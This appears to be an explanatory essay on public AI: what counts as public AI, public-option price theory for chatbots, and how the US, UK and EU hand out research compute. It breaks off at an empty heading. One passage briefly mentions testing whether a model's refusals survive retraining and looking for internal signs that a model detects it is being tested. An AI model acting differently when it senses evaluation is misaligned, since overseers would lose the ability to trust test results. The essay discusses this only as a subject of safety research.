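# Public AI and publicly funded compute as counterweights to private AI companies

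## What public AI is and what it is meant to counterbalance

Public AI is publicly funded artificial intelligence that anyone may use and whose builders are accountable to the public. The term covers the computers used to train AI models, the models themselves, and the services that deliver them to users. In an early white paper, the Public AI Network (2024), a group of researchers and policy specialists, traces the phrase to a 2023 article by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, and compares public AI to older public institutions such as the postal service and the BBC. Governments have built parts of it, often under other names. Singapore has trained language models for Southeast Asia, the European Union gives start-ups time on its supercomputers, and on 2 December 2026 seven European states launched plans for a joint research laboratory. These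 projects respond to private control of AI. According to *Public AI White Paper* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, a small number of private companies develop and control the most advanced AI systems and much of the computing infrastructure.

### From chip to application

Developing a large AI model requires processing power, known as compute, and data such as books, web pages, computer code and pictures. The compute usually comes from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at the same time. One GPU is far too slow, so operators link thousands of them in a data centre and either use the machines themselves or rent them out over the internet, which is the cloud business.

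A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. The parameters start out random. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. After trillions of fragments, the predictions are good. A shorter round of fine-tuning, on selected examples and human ratings, then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some of them. The result is a file of parameters.

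Anyone with the model's file and enough chips can run it. Engineers call this inference, and its costs continue as long as people use the model because each answer takes compute. An application built on top of the model, such as a chat window or a tool that sorts letters for a tax office, passes requests to it and displays the replies.

*European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) divides this chain into five layers: compute, data, models, applications, and the software that runs through all the others. Private control is tightest in compute. A few firms design advanced chips and a few manufacture them, and three American companies hold more than 65% of the cloud market, both in Europe and worldwide. The paper cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) by June 2025. Two were European,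 both from the French company Mistral. According to Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* (2026), the European Commission's envoy for industrial AI put the number of notable models in 2025 at 59 for the United States, 35 for China and two for Europe, including Britain. In his report, he also expects two American data-centre sites to hold more AI capacity by the end of 2026 than the whole of Europe.

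Data holdings are harder to measure because developers keep their best datasets secret. Companies sign exclusive agreements with publishers, and those that run popular services can learn from what their users type, which newcomers can't do. The layers also reinforce each other. Large technology companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI firms raised in 2023, so a model developer that looks independent may depend on a cloud company for both computing power and funding. Many more firms build applications, but most of them rent all the layers below.

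### Three criteria, and three terms that mean something else

The Public AI Network's definition has three parts, all of which a project must meet. *Public access* means that everyone can use the essential capabilities, free or at cost. Publishing code is rarely enough, since price, language or the lack of a suitable computer can still shut people out. *Public accountability* means that the public has ultimate control through some mechanism that can make developers change course, such as a regulator, a public institution or perhaps a citizens' assembly. *Permanent public goods* means that funding and governance keep the result in public hands, so that no later owner can close it off. As a warning, the network cites social media platforms that invite people to build a commons, then restrict it once investors want their return.

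A project can be publicly funded without meeting the permanence criterion. OpenEuroLLM, a European project to train open multilingual models, has public funding for three years, and whether it leaves a permanent public good depends on who pays for the upkeep in year four.

State ownership alone does not make AI public. A defence ministry may own a model outright and let no citizen use it, which fails on access and very likely on accountability. Ownership is not strictly necessary either. The Public AI Network calls it the simple solution of the past, and would accept philanthropic money or a partnership with private firms, provided that the investors cannot block public control or privatize the result. State-owned and public AI can be hard to tell apart. The network's list of public models includes Falcon, which a government research institute in Abu Dhabi developed. Anyone can download Falcon,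 but it is hard to see how the public there controls it.

Open-source AI falls short for different reasons. A company can release a model's parameters (an open-weight model) but keep the training data and code private, and it can decide not to release the next version. Even a fully open model, with data and code included, is of no direct use to someone without the chips to run it. Without public compute, the Swedish developers of GPT-SW3, a publicly supported model, could reach users only by giving the model away. Commercial hosting companies then earned the revenue, while the developers continued to depend on grants. A model can therefore be open without being accessible to the public, and specialists disagree on whether openness or access matters more. The Public AI Network takes access to mean that people can use the service. Tarkowski and Sieker want open licences, open standards or interoperability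 at every layer, so that others can also take the components and build on them.

"Sovereign AI" is about which country has control, so a private company can provide it. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML pledged at the Paris meeting of December 2026 to develop European computing capacity for advanced models. If they succeed, Europe will depend less on American firms and more on two European ones, but the public will gain no new rights. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, criticises the sovereign approach for treating AI as a contest between nations to have the most GPUs. Tarkowski and Sieker redefine sovereignty as resilience, the ability to keep critical services running under stress, and regard a fully self-sufficient European supply chain as neither achievable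 nor desirable.

Since no country outside the leading two or three could build every layer itself, the essay proposes a six-level scale instead of a yes-or-no definition. The scale runs from commercial products with some public features to fully public infrastructure. Most real projects will fall in the middle, combining public models and data with chips from private firms.

### Four forms of public provision

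Governments that want more public AI can intervene at different points in the supply chain, and what they can change depends on where they intervene.

With *granted compute*, the state owns or rents a supercomputer and gives time on it to people who apply, usually measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor used for one hour). The European Union's "AI factories" are one example. They give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The American and British research resources work the same way. Grants let more people build models, but they don't determine what people build unless the state attaches conditions, and they leave the market for chips unchanged.

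*Publicly trained models* are an intervention one layer up. AI Singapore, a national programme that began in 2017, trains a family of language models named SEA-LION specifically for Southeast Asian languages. Commercial developers have less reason to serve speakers of small languages, so public funding is easy to justify here, and a government can make a real difference at a modest scale compared with the largest companies.

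In a *publicly run service*, the state, or a body at arm's length from it, would host a model, pay for inference and offer the result to everyone, much as a public broadcaster offers programmes. People could choose it instead of a commercial assistant, which makes it a "public option" in economic policy terms. The Public AI Network's white paper, as revised in October 2024, listed no existing service of this kind, but pointed to a proposal by Brandon Jackson, one of the network's contributors, for a "British AI Corporation" modelled on the BBC. Inference costs are probably the reason there was no example. A training grant ends, but a popular service becomes more expensive to run with each new user, so somebody has to decide early whether taxes or fees will cover the cost.

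The fourth form is the *joint laboratory*, in which several states pool compute, money and staff. The newest case is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission are combining public compute with private investment. A consortium of states will own a non-profit laboratory, which will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the compute among them, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027 and that the aim is to rely less on American and Chinese providers. However, one of the founding partners is the American chip designer AMD. Proposals of this kind are often called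 a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, although they differ a good deal.

### Two grievances

Two complaints about private AI companies motivate these projects, and advocates tend to run them together.

One complaint is that governments, regulators and businesses become dependent on a few firms. Tarkowski and Sieker argue that when those firms control the infrastructure and there is no credible alternative, everyone else has to accept their technical choices, prices and business models. According to the Public AI Network, this usually happens because a company offers its service cheaply or free, customers build their work around it, and leaving becomes hard. The company then raises the price or lowers the quality. The network thinks regulation helps only in part, because a company can withdraw from a market whose rules it dislikes. Its example is Meta, which declined to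 release one of its Llama models in the European Union.

The complaint is also political. Public administration, hospitals and defence now use AI services, and a foreign government can interfere with the supply. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the Paris meeting that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where the risks of dependency are greatest.

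How much this matters depends on the layer. The lock-in argument relies on an analogy with app stores and social networks, but models may well be easier to replace. Tarkowski and Sieker themselves cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as a sign that the first mover's advantage is shrinking, because techniques such as distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) let others follow with limited resources. If so, an agency that falls out with its model supplier can switch, perhaps to an open-weight model on its own machines. It can't replace the makers of its chips this way. The essay *Public AI* acknowledges this and expects most public initiatives to remain dependent on others for compute, but sees fewer obstacles for data and models.

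The other complaint concerns knowledge about safety, meaning how AI systems fail, how people might misuse them and how to keep them under control. A company that trains a model has the parameters, the data, the record of the training run and the versions it chose not to release. Outsiders usually have *black-box access*, which means they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. A tester with black-box access who asks a thousand dangerous questions and gets a thousand refusals can't be sure the model would refuse others. *White-box access* lets a researcher inspect and alter the parameters and the activity inside the model. With it, the tester could retrain the model on a handful of examples to find out whether the refusals survive, or look for internal signals that the model is detecting a test. Everyone has white-box access to open-weight models, but for closed commercial models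 it is generally limited to the company and those it chooses to admit.

One concern is that the people best placed to see the risks work for firms that gain from moving fast. The Public AI Network predicts that safety work may be among the first things to go when companies have to cut costs, and cites the 2023 layoffs of AI ethics staff. The layoffs are weak evidence at best, because ethics and safety teams are often different people. Firms also have commercial reasons to avoid models that embarrass their customers, and outsiders can't easily measure how much safety knowledge stays unpublished. It is harder to dispute the weaker complaint that the same managers decide how much safety research to do, how much of it to publish, and when to ship the product.

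### Why one remedy may not serve for both

If a group of states trained a model as good as the best commercial ones and offered it to every school and hospital, those users would have another supplier and depend less on private companies. Whether anyone learned more about how such models fail would depend on how the new laboratory used its compute and its researchers' time, and a laboratory told to catch up has strong reason to use both for that. At the Paris meeting, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said of Europe and its rivals that "we can win this race and we want to win this race". He was speaking of European AI in general, but a public sponsor who talks like this has an interest in speed too.

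In their brief, Tarkowski and Sieker treat AI as a "normal technology", set aside the debate on existential risk as polarised, and recommend measures on compute, models and data. They value trustworthiness and public purpose, but their plan includes no research into controlling very capable systems. On their premises, a programme for independence can be complete without it. Libnanews lists models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools to speed up science among the EFAI's research directions. None of these is safety research by name, though the laboratory's management has yet to set the first programmes.

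The Public AI Network lists the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) as an example of a public auditing service. A state body that examines private companies' models can add a great deal to public knowledge of their dangers, but it does not provide an alternative to them, and it needs the companies' cooperation to see more than a customer can.

The Public AI Network responds that public builders, free of the pressure to outdo rivals every few months, would develop better safety practices, which private firms could adopt or governments could impose. It also argues that staff who moved between public laboratories, regulators and companies would spread this knowledge. On this account, one institution serves both purposes. But the argument assumes that the public builder is outside the race, and whether that is true will vary by project.

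So there are two tests for any public initiative, and a project may pass one and fail the other.

- **Independence gained.** If a private supplier raised its price, changed its terms or withdrew, what could researchers, public bodies and citizens still do that they could not have done without the initiative? The answer has to name the layer, since a public model on rented machines frees its users from the model's developer and leaves them tied to the cloud company.
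- **Safety capacity added.** Does the initiative bring people, compute or white-box access to the study of how AI systems fail and how to control them, beyond what would have been there anyway? Economists call that last condition additionality. Money for more capable models does not count towards it, even if the sponsor is a government.

A grant of a million GPU-hours to a university can increase its independence from private companies without adding safety capacity, or add safety capacity without increasing independence. If the university uses the hours to train a medical model that it would otherwise have had to rent from a company, it becomes less dependent on companies for models but no less dependent on the chipmaker, and it adds no safety capacity. If a group there uses the hours to study why a model's refusals break down, and could not have paid for them otherwise, the grant adds safety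 capacity but no independence.

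## How a public option is supposed to discipline private firms

A publicly run AI service could help even people who never use it, if private companies had to consider it when setting prices and terms. This is the central claim of public option theory, which Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott, law professors at Vanderbilt and Yale, set out in their 2019 book *The Public Option*. They define a public option as universal and affordable, according to Vanderbilt University's *Public options can strengthen society* (2019). Their American examples, according to a review in Democracy Journal, include libraries, where people can borrow books they could also buy from a shop, and the Post Office, which people can use instead of FedEx to send a parcel.

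The theory does not fit every market. Where each competitor would have to lay its own power lines or pipes, a single regulated provider makes more sense, according to an interview about the book in The American Prospect. Sitaraman and Alstott are also wary of vouchers, which subsidise the customers of private firms. If supply can't grow, the extra money may mostly push up prices, according to a Manhattan Institute review of the book. The same concern applies to AI while chips are scarce, because government credits for private cloud services are close to vouchers.

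Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) apply the theory to language models in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, proposing that governments run publicly developed models as a baseline that private products must match or exceed to win business. They were responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the United States to take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that a government with that much stock would gain whenever the companies grew and would be tempted to remove rules that slowed them down. A public option leaves the companies in private hands and competes with them. It is supposed to affect them through prices and standards, by giving customers a guaranteed fallback, and by showing what the service really costs.

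### Deriving the price ceiling

Suppose a private chatbot and a public one both cost *c* dollars a month per user to serve, and the public one charges exactly that. A user values each point of quality at *v* dollars. The net benefit of a service is then its quality times *v*, minus its price. The user will stay with the private firm, at price *p*, only if

*v* × (private quality) − *p* ≥ *v* × (public quality) − *c*

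which rearranges to

*p* ≤ *c* + *v* × (private quality − public quality).

A private firm competing with a public option can charge users no more than the cost of serving them plus the value of whatever makes its product better than the public one.

In a hypothetical market, serving a user costs $5 a month, each point of quality is worth $0.50 a month to the user, the private model scores 100 and the public one scores 80. With no alternative, the user would pay up to $50 for the private model. With the public model available at cost, the most the user would pay is $5 + $0.50 × 20, or $15. The public model can limit the price without winning any customers. If the firm charges $14, every such user stays with it and pays $36 less than the firm could otherwise have charged.

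The ceiling is much higher for people who need the best model. A programmer who values each point at $3 would pay up to $65. Firms can sell different plans to different groups, so a public model protects casual users far better than professionals. Governments can lower the ceiling with subsidies. If taxes covered the whole cost and the public service were free, the casual user's ceiling would fall to $10.

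### What open-weight models leave for a public model to do

Now suppose a company releases an open-weight model with a quality of 90. Any hosting firm can run it, so competition among hosts should push its price towards the $5 it costs to serve. The private firm's ceiling falls to $5 + $0.50 × 10, or $10. The public model no longer affects the price, because the ceiling depends only on a casual user's best alternative, and the open-weight model gives that user a net benefit of $40, compared with $35 from the public one.

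In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, likewise describe open-source and Chinese competitors as only a few months behind, and add that they give away the kind of model that the leading companies sell. To lower prices for the average user, a public model sold at cost would have to trail the leaders by less than these free models do. Schneier and Sanders concede that Apertus, the Swiss public model they hold up as an example, doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance benchmarks.

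A public model can still affect prices in a few cases. Quality varies by task and language, so a model that trails badly in English may be the best alternative for speakers of a language that commercial developers neglect. Hosts of the open-weight model may also charge well above cost. If they charged $12 instead of $5, the price ceiling would be $17 without the public model and $15 with it.

The strongest case for a public model is probably as insurance against companies no longer releasing open-weight models. In the example, if the best private model gains 2.5 points a month, the open-weight model's 10-point gap is a four-month lag and the public model's 20-point gap is an eight-month lag. If the open-weight developer releases nothing more, its model stays at 90 while the private one improves, and the ceiling rises by $1.25 a month. After four months the ceiling reaches $15, but by then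 the public model has also reached 90 and holds it there. A year after the last open release, the ceiling would be $15 with the public model and $25 without it. This assumes that the public team could keep up its pace without new open-weight models to learn from, which is far from certain.

### Standards, a fallback and known costs

A public option might also improve terms other than price. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, on his site Schneier on Security, Schneier wants public models to set a baseline of quality and ethical development practices. The same arithmetic shows when this would work. Suppose only the public service guarantees that nobody will sell or train on users' conversations, and the casual user would pay $4 a month for that guarantee. If no open-weight model is available, the most the private firm can charge drops from $15 to $11. The firm can accept the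 lower price or offer the guarantee itself and charge $15 again. It will offer the guarantee if the user's data is worth less than $4 a month to it.

A public standard only works if users notice the difference and care about it. Privacy is easy to explain, but open-weight models weaken the privacy argument for a public option, since people can run the smaller ones on a laptop without sending their data to anyone. Sanders and Schneier say Apertus is far ahead of commercial models on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European rules, including copyright. Most users would struggle to check any of these, and a person choosing a chatbot may care very little about whether its developer licensed the training data. Public bodies are more promising customers because they can write such standards into their contracts.

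A fallback matters when a supplier withdraws or exploits a customer's dependence. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) apply this to the American government in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy centre that Sitaraman directs. They fear that a sole supplier could refuse service over a political disagreement, and cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine as a warning. They argue that a public system would help even if the government never sold access to it, because a company has to bid more carefully when it knows its customer could do the work in-house.

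A guaranteed fallback needs spare capacity. If a private service with millions of users closed, a public one would need enough chips to serve them all, and idle chips are expensive. Schneier expects that demand could exceed capacity and that a public agency would have to decide how to distribute access. People without access would have no fallback, and the price ceiling wouldn't protect them either.

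The idea that public provision shows the true cost of a service comes from economic regulation. In yardstick competition, a regulator pays a firm according to what similar firms spend, so a firm can't earn more by inflating its own costs. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, *The Public Option* adapts this idea by having public provision give consumers the cost information. The argument goes back to a speech on public electricity that Franklin Roosevelt gave in Portland, Oregon, in 1932. A buyer who sees only a $15 price for a chatbot can't tell whether it covers costs or is mostly profit, but published accounts from a public service could show that $5 is enough.

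A public body's costs are a useful yardstick only if it pays realistic prices. The pilot of NAIRR, the American research resource, relies largely on donations from private companies, so its budget is a poor guide to what its computing costs. The Swiss trained Apertus on a supercomputer they already had, so any figure for the model's cost depends on how much of the machine's cost accountants assign to it.

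### Public options that raise prices

A public option can also raise private prices. Kang (2023), in *The Public Option and Optimal Redistribution*, models a market in which public and private suppliers need the same input, such as land for housing or teachers for schools. The public option takes customers from private suppliers, which lowers private prices, but it also uses some of the input, which raises them. Either effect can be larger, though the second disappears when the input is abundant.

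Kang cites studies of other markets that found private prices moved in both directions. Public pharmacies in Chile led private pharmacies to raise prices by 1.1%, possibly because the most price-sensitive customers left and the private shops could charge the rest more. American grocery chains lowered their prices when school lunch programmes expanded. Housing built with a federal tax credit raised house prices by 6.5% in low-income neighbourhoods and lowered them by 2.5% in high-income ones.

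In AI the scarce inputs are chips and engineers. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, writes in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a government building its own model would have to bid for both against the best-financed companies in history. Public buying could therefore raise *c* in the formula, and each extra dollar of cost raises the ceiling by a dollar. This effect is surely tiny for a national programme with a few thousand chips, but a public laboratory that tried to match the leading companies would buy on a much larger scale.

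Evidence from AI itself is thin. Neither Sanders and Schneier nor Sitaraman and Pascal name a company that changed its prices or terms because of a public model. Sanders and Schneier only call Apertus "suggestive" of the pressure that public institutions could apply. There may have been an effect on the market for computing in India, where the government's IndiaAI programme arranged for ten companies to offer more than 18,000 GPUs at discounted rates. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, note that these rates were below the global price and that the companies' other clients might ask for the same, but don't report that any did. They also mention concerns that bidding on price alone encourages suppliers to offer old chips, in which case the low rates would be a poor guide to what current ones cost. Schneier and Sanders argue that the leading AI models are so alike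 that prices are under pressure, and that free open-weight models make things worse for the companies. This is plausible, but they give no figures, and it would be hard to separate the effect of free models from that of competition among the paid ones.

### The Vanderbilt proposal and Lockwood's critique

Sitaraman and Pascal have the most ambitious plan. They want the American government to build more public data centres, train and host models on them, organise public data for training, and hire many more AI specialists. They would combine this with public-utility rules. One rule would stop a company from controlling several layers of the supply chain at once, as American law once barred railways from owning the coal companies that shipped on them. Another would require chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers to serve all customers on equal terms. They also argue that private firms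 under-invest in safety research, and that the government needs its own models so that public employees and independent non-profit researchers can test them.

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, who worked on government supercomputers before moving to the AI infrastructure business, objects most to Sitaraman and Pascal's assumptions about staff. They expect to find "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he says there is no such thing in AI. He argues that the government would have to pay some researchers more than it pays the president to compete with private companies. It would also need a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people, and he doubts that an organisation that works by consensus can offer such a workplace.

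He also thinks that the government can't do without private suppliers. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have run national supercomputers for decades through contractors and technology companies, and much of the software that AI developers use is already open source. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all advanced chips, whoever designs them. Public machines would also be less reliable than private ones, because a public data centre could stand idle for days or weeks when Congress fails to pass a budget, which no private owner would tolerate. The risk of shutdowns is particularly damaging to the idea of a guaranteed fallback.

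Sitaraman and Pascal wrote before Lockwood's critique, but they had answered some of it in advance. They point to the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the internet as proof that the government can build difficult technology when it needs to. Lockwood replies that there was no profit in going to the moon, whereas AI is a feature of products that already make money, so the government has to compete for the same people. That seems right to me as a matter of hiring, though it doesn't show that

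 public money can't produce a useful model with a smaller and less expensive team.

On staffing, Sitaraman had already proposed a dedicated U.S. Artificial Intelligence Service with Ramsay Eyre in 2023, according to Vanderbilt University's *Project on Public Options and Governance*. A new service could hire faster and offer a clearer mission, but it would still need the money to compete. Schneier and Sanders instead write that if the public is paying, salaries should match those in the civil service, and researchers who don't like that can leave. They accept Lockwood's prediction more than they refute it. In testimony to the Canadian parliament published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger also attributed the talent gap to company salaries and said it would take a long time to correct. He would start by regulating the companies more seriously.

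The reply to the objection about suppliers is better. Inside AI Policy's *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation* reports Schneier as saying that public AI does not require governments to own the whole supply chain. Public bodies can also choose suppliers that are easier to replace. Sitaraman and Parek write that the designers of Dawn, a British public supercomputer at Cambridge, bought Intel chips because they worried that Nvidia's proprietary software would tie them to Nvidia. Dawn still depends on a private chipmaker, but its operators should find it easier to switch to another.

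Lockwood's objections therefore apply most strongly to a public laboratory that tries to match the leading companies. He calls building frontier models in order to inspect them "not tractable" and would prefer that the government earn the companies' cooperation. A modest public model is much easier to staff and fund, as the Swiss have shown. But a commercial open-weight release can keep such a model from having any effect on prices, and the public model's cost would then have to be justified by its standards, the languages it supports and its value as insurance.

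## How national research resources hand out compute

Governments have given scientists free time on supercomputers for decades, and public AI programmes mostly use the same procedure. A researcher describes a project and asks for a number of GPU-hours. If reviewers approve the request, a computing centre opens an account with that many hours. The grant rarely includes money, so the researcher usually has to pay for salaries and data from other sources. Countries differ most in who owns the machines, which matters more for independence from private companies than the size of the grant.

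### The American pilot and its donors

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 under an executive order by President Biden. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, leads it. NSF set up a web portal for the pilot instead of building a supercomputer. Government agencies and companies use the portal to offer resources they already have. According to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for bids to run the permanent version, 14 other agencies and 28 private partners contribute computing, data, models and licensed software. At the launch, Nvidia pledged computing and software worth $30 million, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its cloud.

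Because the contributions come in kind, a NAIRR grant has no standard size. One team may receive GPU-hours on a university supercomputer, while another receives a quota of queries to a commercial model, which gives it only black-box access. The pilot is therefore usually measured by headcount. NSF reported more than 400 research teams and educators in the first 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, an announcement by the San Diego Supercomputer Center (Bruch 2026), reports about 900 after two and a half years, in all 50 states. These counts are good evidence of demand, but they don't measure how much compute anyone received, because a teacher with a classroom licence counts as much as a laboratory that trained a model.

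According to *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the spending package for the 2026 fiscal year included only $30 million for the NAIRR pilot, out of $8.75 billion for NSF. The pilot has added about 360 teams a year, so even if all the money went on compute, which it doesn't, it would come to about $83,000 per new team. The federal task force that designed NAIRR had asked in January 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years, or roughly $430 million a year.

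In September 2026, NSF gave the San Diego centre $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The new body will run a single portal, train and support users, and coordinate the donors. The award averages $7 million a year, compared with the $55 million to $65 million the task force had expected an operator to cost. NSF barred the centre from using the award to buy or run the machines that researchers compute on, to hold the competitions that decide which resources join, or to do its own research. If a cloud company stopped giving credits, the centre could notify users and help them move, but it couldn't replace the credits. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

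Some of the supply would not be affected if a donor left. The Texas centre also leads the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a large supercomputing project that NSF itself is paying for. The centre's director, Dan Stanzione, expects the facility to provide the computing that NAIRR users need "at scale".

### A bill with no money in it

No law specifically authorizes NAIRR. President Trump revoked the order that created the pilot, and an NSF spokesman had to confirm that it was still operating, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The CREATE AI Act, which senators first introduced in July 2023, would make the resource permanent. The current Congress has two versions of the bill, H.R. 2385 in the House and S. 4441 in the Senate.

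In the US, one law usually sets up a federal programme, often naming a sum that Congress may spend on it, and a yearly appropriation then supplies the money. The Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act* (2026), authorises no sum. The Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments, noted that the House bill didn't either when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced it in March 2025.

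The House sponsors presented NAIRR's reliance on donations from agencies and companies as an advantage, because it could run "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure", as their press release put it. Companies could give cash as well as services, according to Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025). The White House was cutting agency budgets at the time, so a bill that cost nothing was easier to defend. But according to CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced*, private donations are unlikely to make up for missing federal money, and NSF would then have to pay for NAIRR with money from its other research.

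As introduced, the House bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 2385* (2025), guarantees a free tier of access "based on appropriated funds and anticipated costs and demand", so Congress could fund it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the plan as donations instead of new appropriations. If Congress appropriates nothing, the free tier would depend on what donors give each year. The Senate bill also relies on contributions, from states as well as agencies and private bodies, and lets NSF charge some users fees.

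Both bills have nearly the same eligibility rules. Researchers, teachers and students qualify if they belong to an American university, a non-profit, a federal agency, a government-funded research centre, or a small business that already has federal funding. Unaffiliated programmers and start-ups that have never won a federal grant do not qualify unless officials make an exception. NAIRR would therefore be publicly funded and open to a large professional group, but it would not meet the Public AI Network's test of access for everyone.

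The bills would require little of recipients in return. Under the Senate version, NSF would have to adopt policies that encourage users to make their software open source, but a small business could develop a product on free compute and keep the code private. The House bill, as introduced, required NSF to give "a significant percentage" of the compute to projects mainly about safety, security, privacy, ethics or similar public-interest topics, and to favour such projects when demand exceeded supply. The Senate bill has no equivalent.

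The House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. It had first replaced the text, making what it calls conforming and technical changes, and added a requirement that NAIRR's resources work together. The bill is one of 11 that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had originally published as a single draft. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of those that the committee approved had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

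Recombining the parts of the package could hurt NAIRR, because the original draft would also override some state AI laws for three years, the most disputed idea in the package. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises Politico reporting that by late November Trahan was rewriting the safety part and might advance it without Obernolte. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans still want to pass the summer legislation before 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of the chamber. That legislation includes $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, so lawmakers are willing to specify funding in some cases.

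If Congress does nothing by then, both versions of the CREATE AI Act expire and the sponsors have to start again. They would be in a decent position, since the House bill has 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385*, and Democrats will have majorities in both chambers. In the meantime, NAIRR depends on yearly appropriations, NSF's goodwill and its donors.

### Britain: public machines and tiers of access

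The UK government bought its own supercomputers for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), and universities host them. Isambard-AI in Bristol cost £225 million, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and has been fully operational since July 2025. Dawn in Cambridge has about 1,000 Intel chips. Zenith is a newer addition. UK Research and Innovation, the state funding body, runs most of the calls for applications.

Access comes in tiers. The smallest offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, enough to run four or five chips for three months, and the largest offers 1.4 million, enough for about 650 chips over the same period. The small grant equals less than two hours of Isambard-AI's full capacity, and the large one nearly 11 days. At full use, the machine could supply 34 of the largest grants a year, with nothing left for other grants. Operators use tiers because they can't serve hundreds of users and also give many of them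 a substantial share of the machine.

Tiers also let reviewers judge small and large requests differently. For a small request, they mainly need to know that the code will run and the project is sensible, and a slow review would do more harm than the occasional wasted grant. A request for a million hours has to compete with others, because approving it means refusing someone else. Applicants don't pay, but they usually have to report afterwards on what they did.

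The UK government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" (*UK Compute Roadmap*, 2025). An AI exaFLOPS is a billion billion simple, low-precision operations per second, the sort that AI models use. Ministers promised up to £1 billion for the expansion.

Promises of this kind warrant some caution. In August 2024, a few weeks after taking office, the same government shelved £500 million that its predecessor had pledged to AIRR, along with an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, because the previous ministers hadn't budgeted for them. It revived the Edinburgh project in 2025. A researcher planning a five-year programme around public compute would have seen the national plan reversed twice in about a year. Machines that already exist have been more secure, as nobody proposed switching off Isambard-AI to save money.

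### Europe's factories and gigafactories

EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU, participating countries and private members, buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them. EuroHPC and the host country each control a share of the machine's time. AI Factories add staff, training and data services to these machines, and EU money covers up to half the cost of a new AI-optimised system for them. EuroHPC had selected 19 AI Factories by October 2025, and the Commission puts total EU and national spending on the programme at about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027.

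There are fewer new machines than factories, because several factories opened on supercomputers that EuroHPC had ordered before the programme existed, such as LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. The largest machine is JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, which began operating in 2025 with around 24,000 Nvidia chips. Other sites are waiting for hardware or upgrading what they have, so at first the programme mostly improved access to existing capacity. This still helps small firms, which used to find scientific supercomputers hard to get into because the application forms were long and the staff were used to working with physicists.

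EuroHPC offers start-ups and small businesses three routes to compute. A "playground" grant quickly gives a first-time user about 5,000 GPU-hours, a "fast lane" grant gives up to 50,000, and larger projects compete in regular calls. Companies working on eligible innovation projects pay nothing but must submit a report. The EU is more generous to firms than the American bills would be, because a European start-up doesn't need an earlier state grant to qualify.

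Gigafactories are separate and much bigger. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it wanted four sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each, about four times as many as JUPITER has, and a €20 billion fund to help build them. In April it raised the number of sites to as many as five, and by June consortia had sent in 76 proposals. But private investors are supposed to supply most of the capital and will want paying customers. Public bodies would get a reserved portion of the capacity in return for their contribution. A gigafactory is closer to a subsidised cloud company than to a shared scientific instrument, so its chips shouldn't be counted among those that researchers can use for free.

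### Other designs

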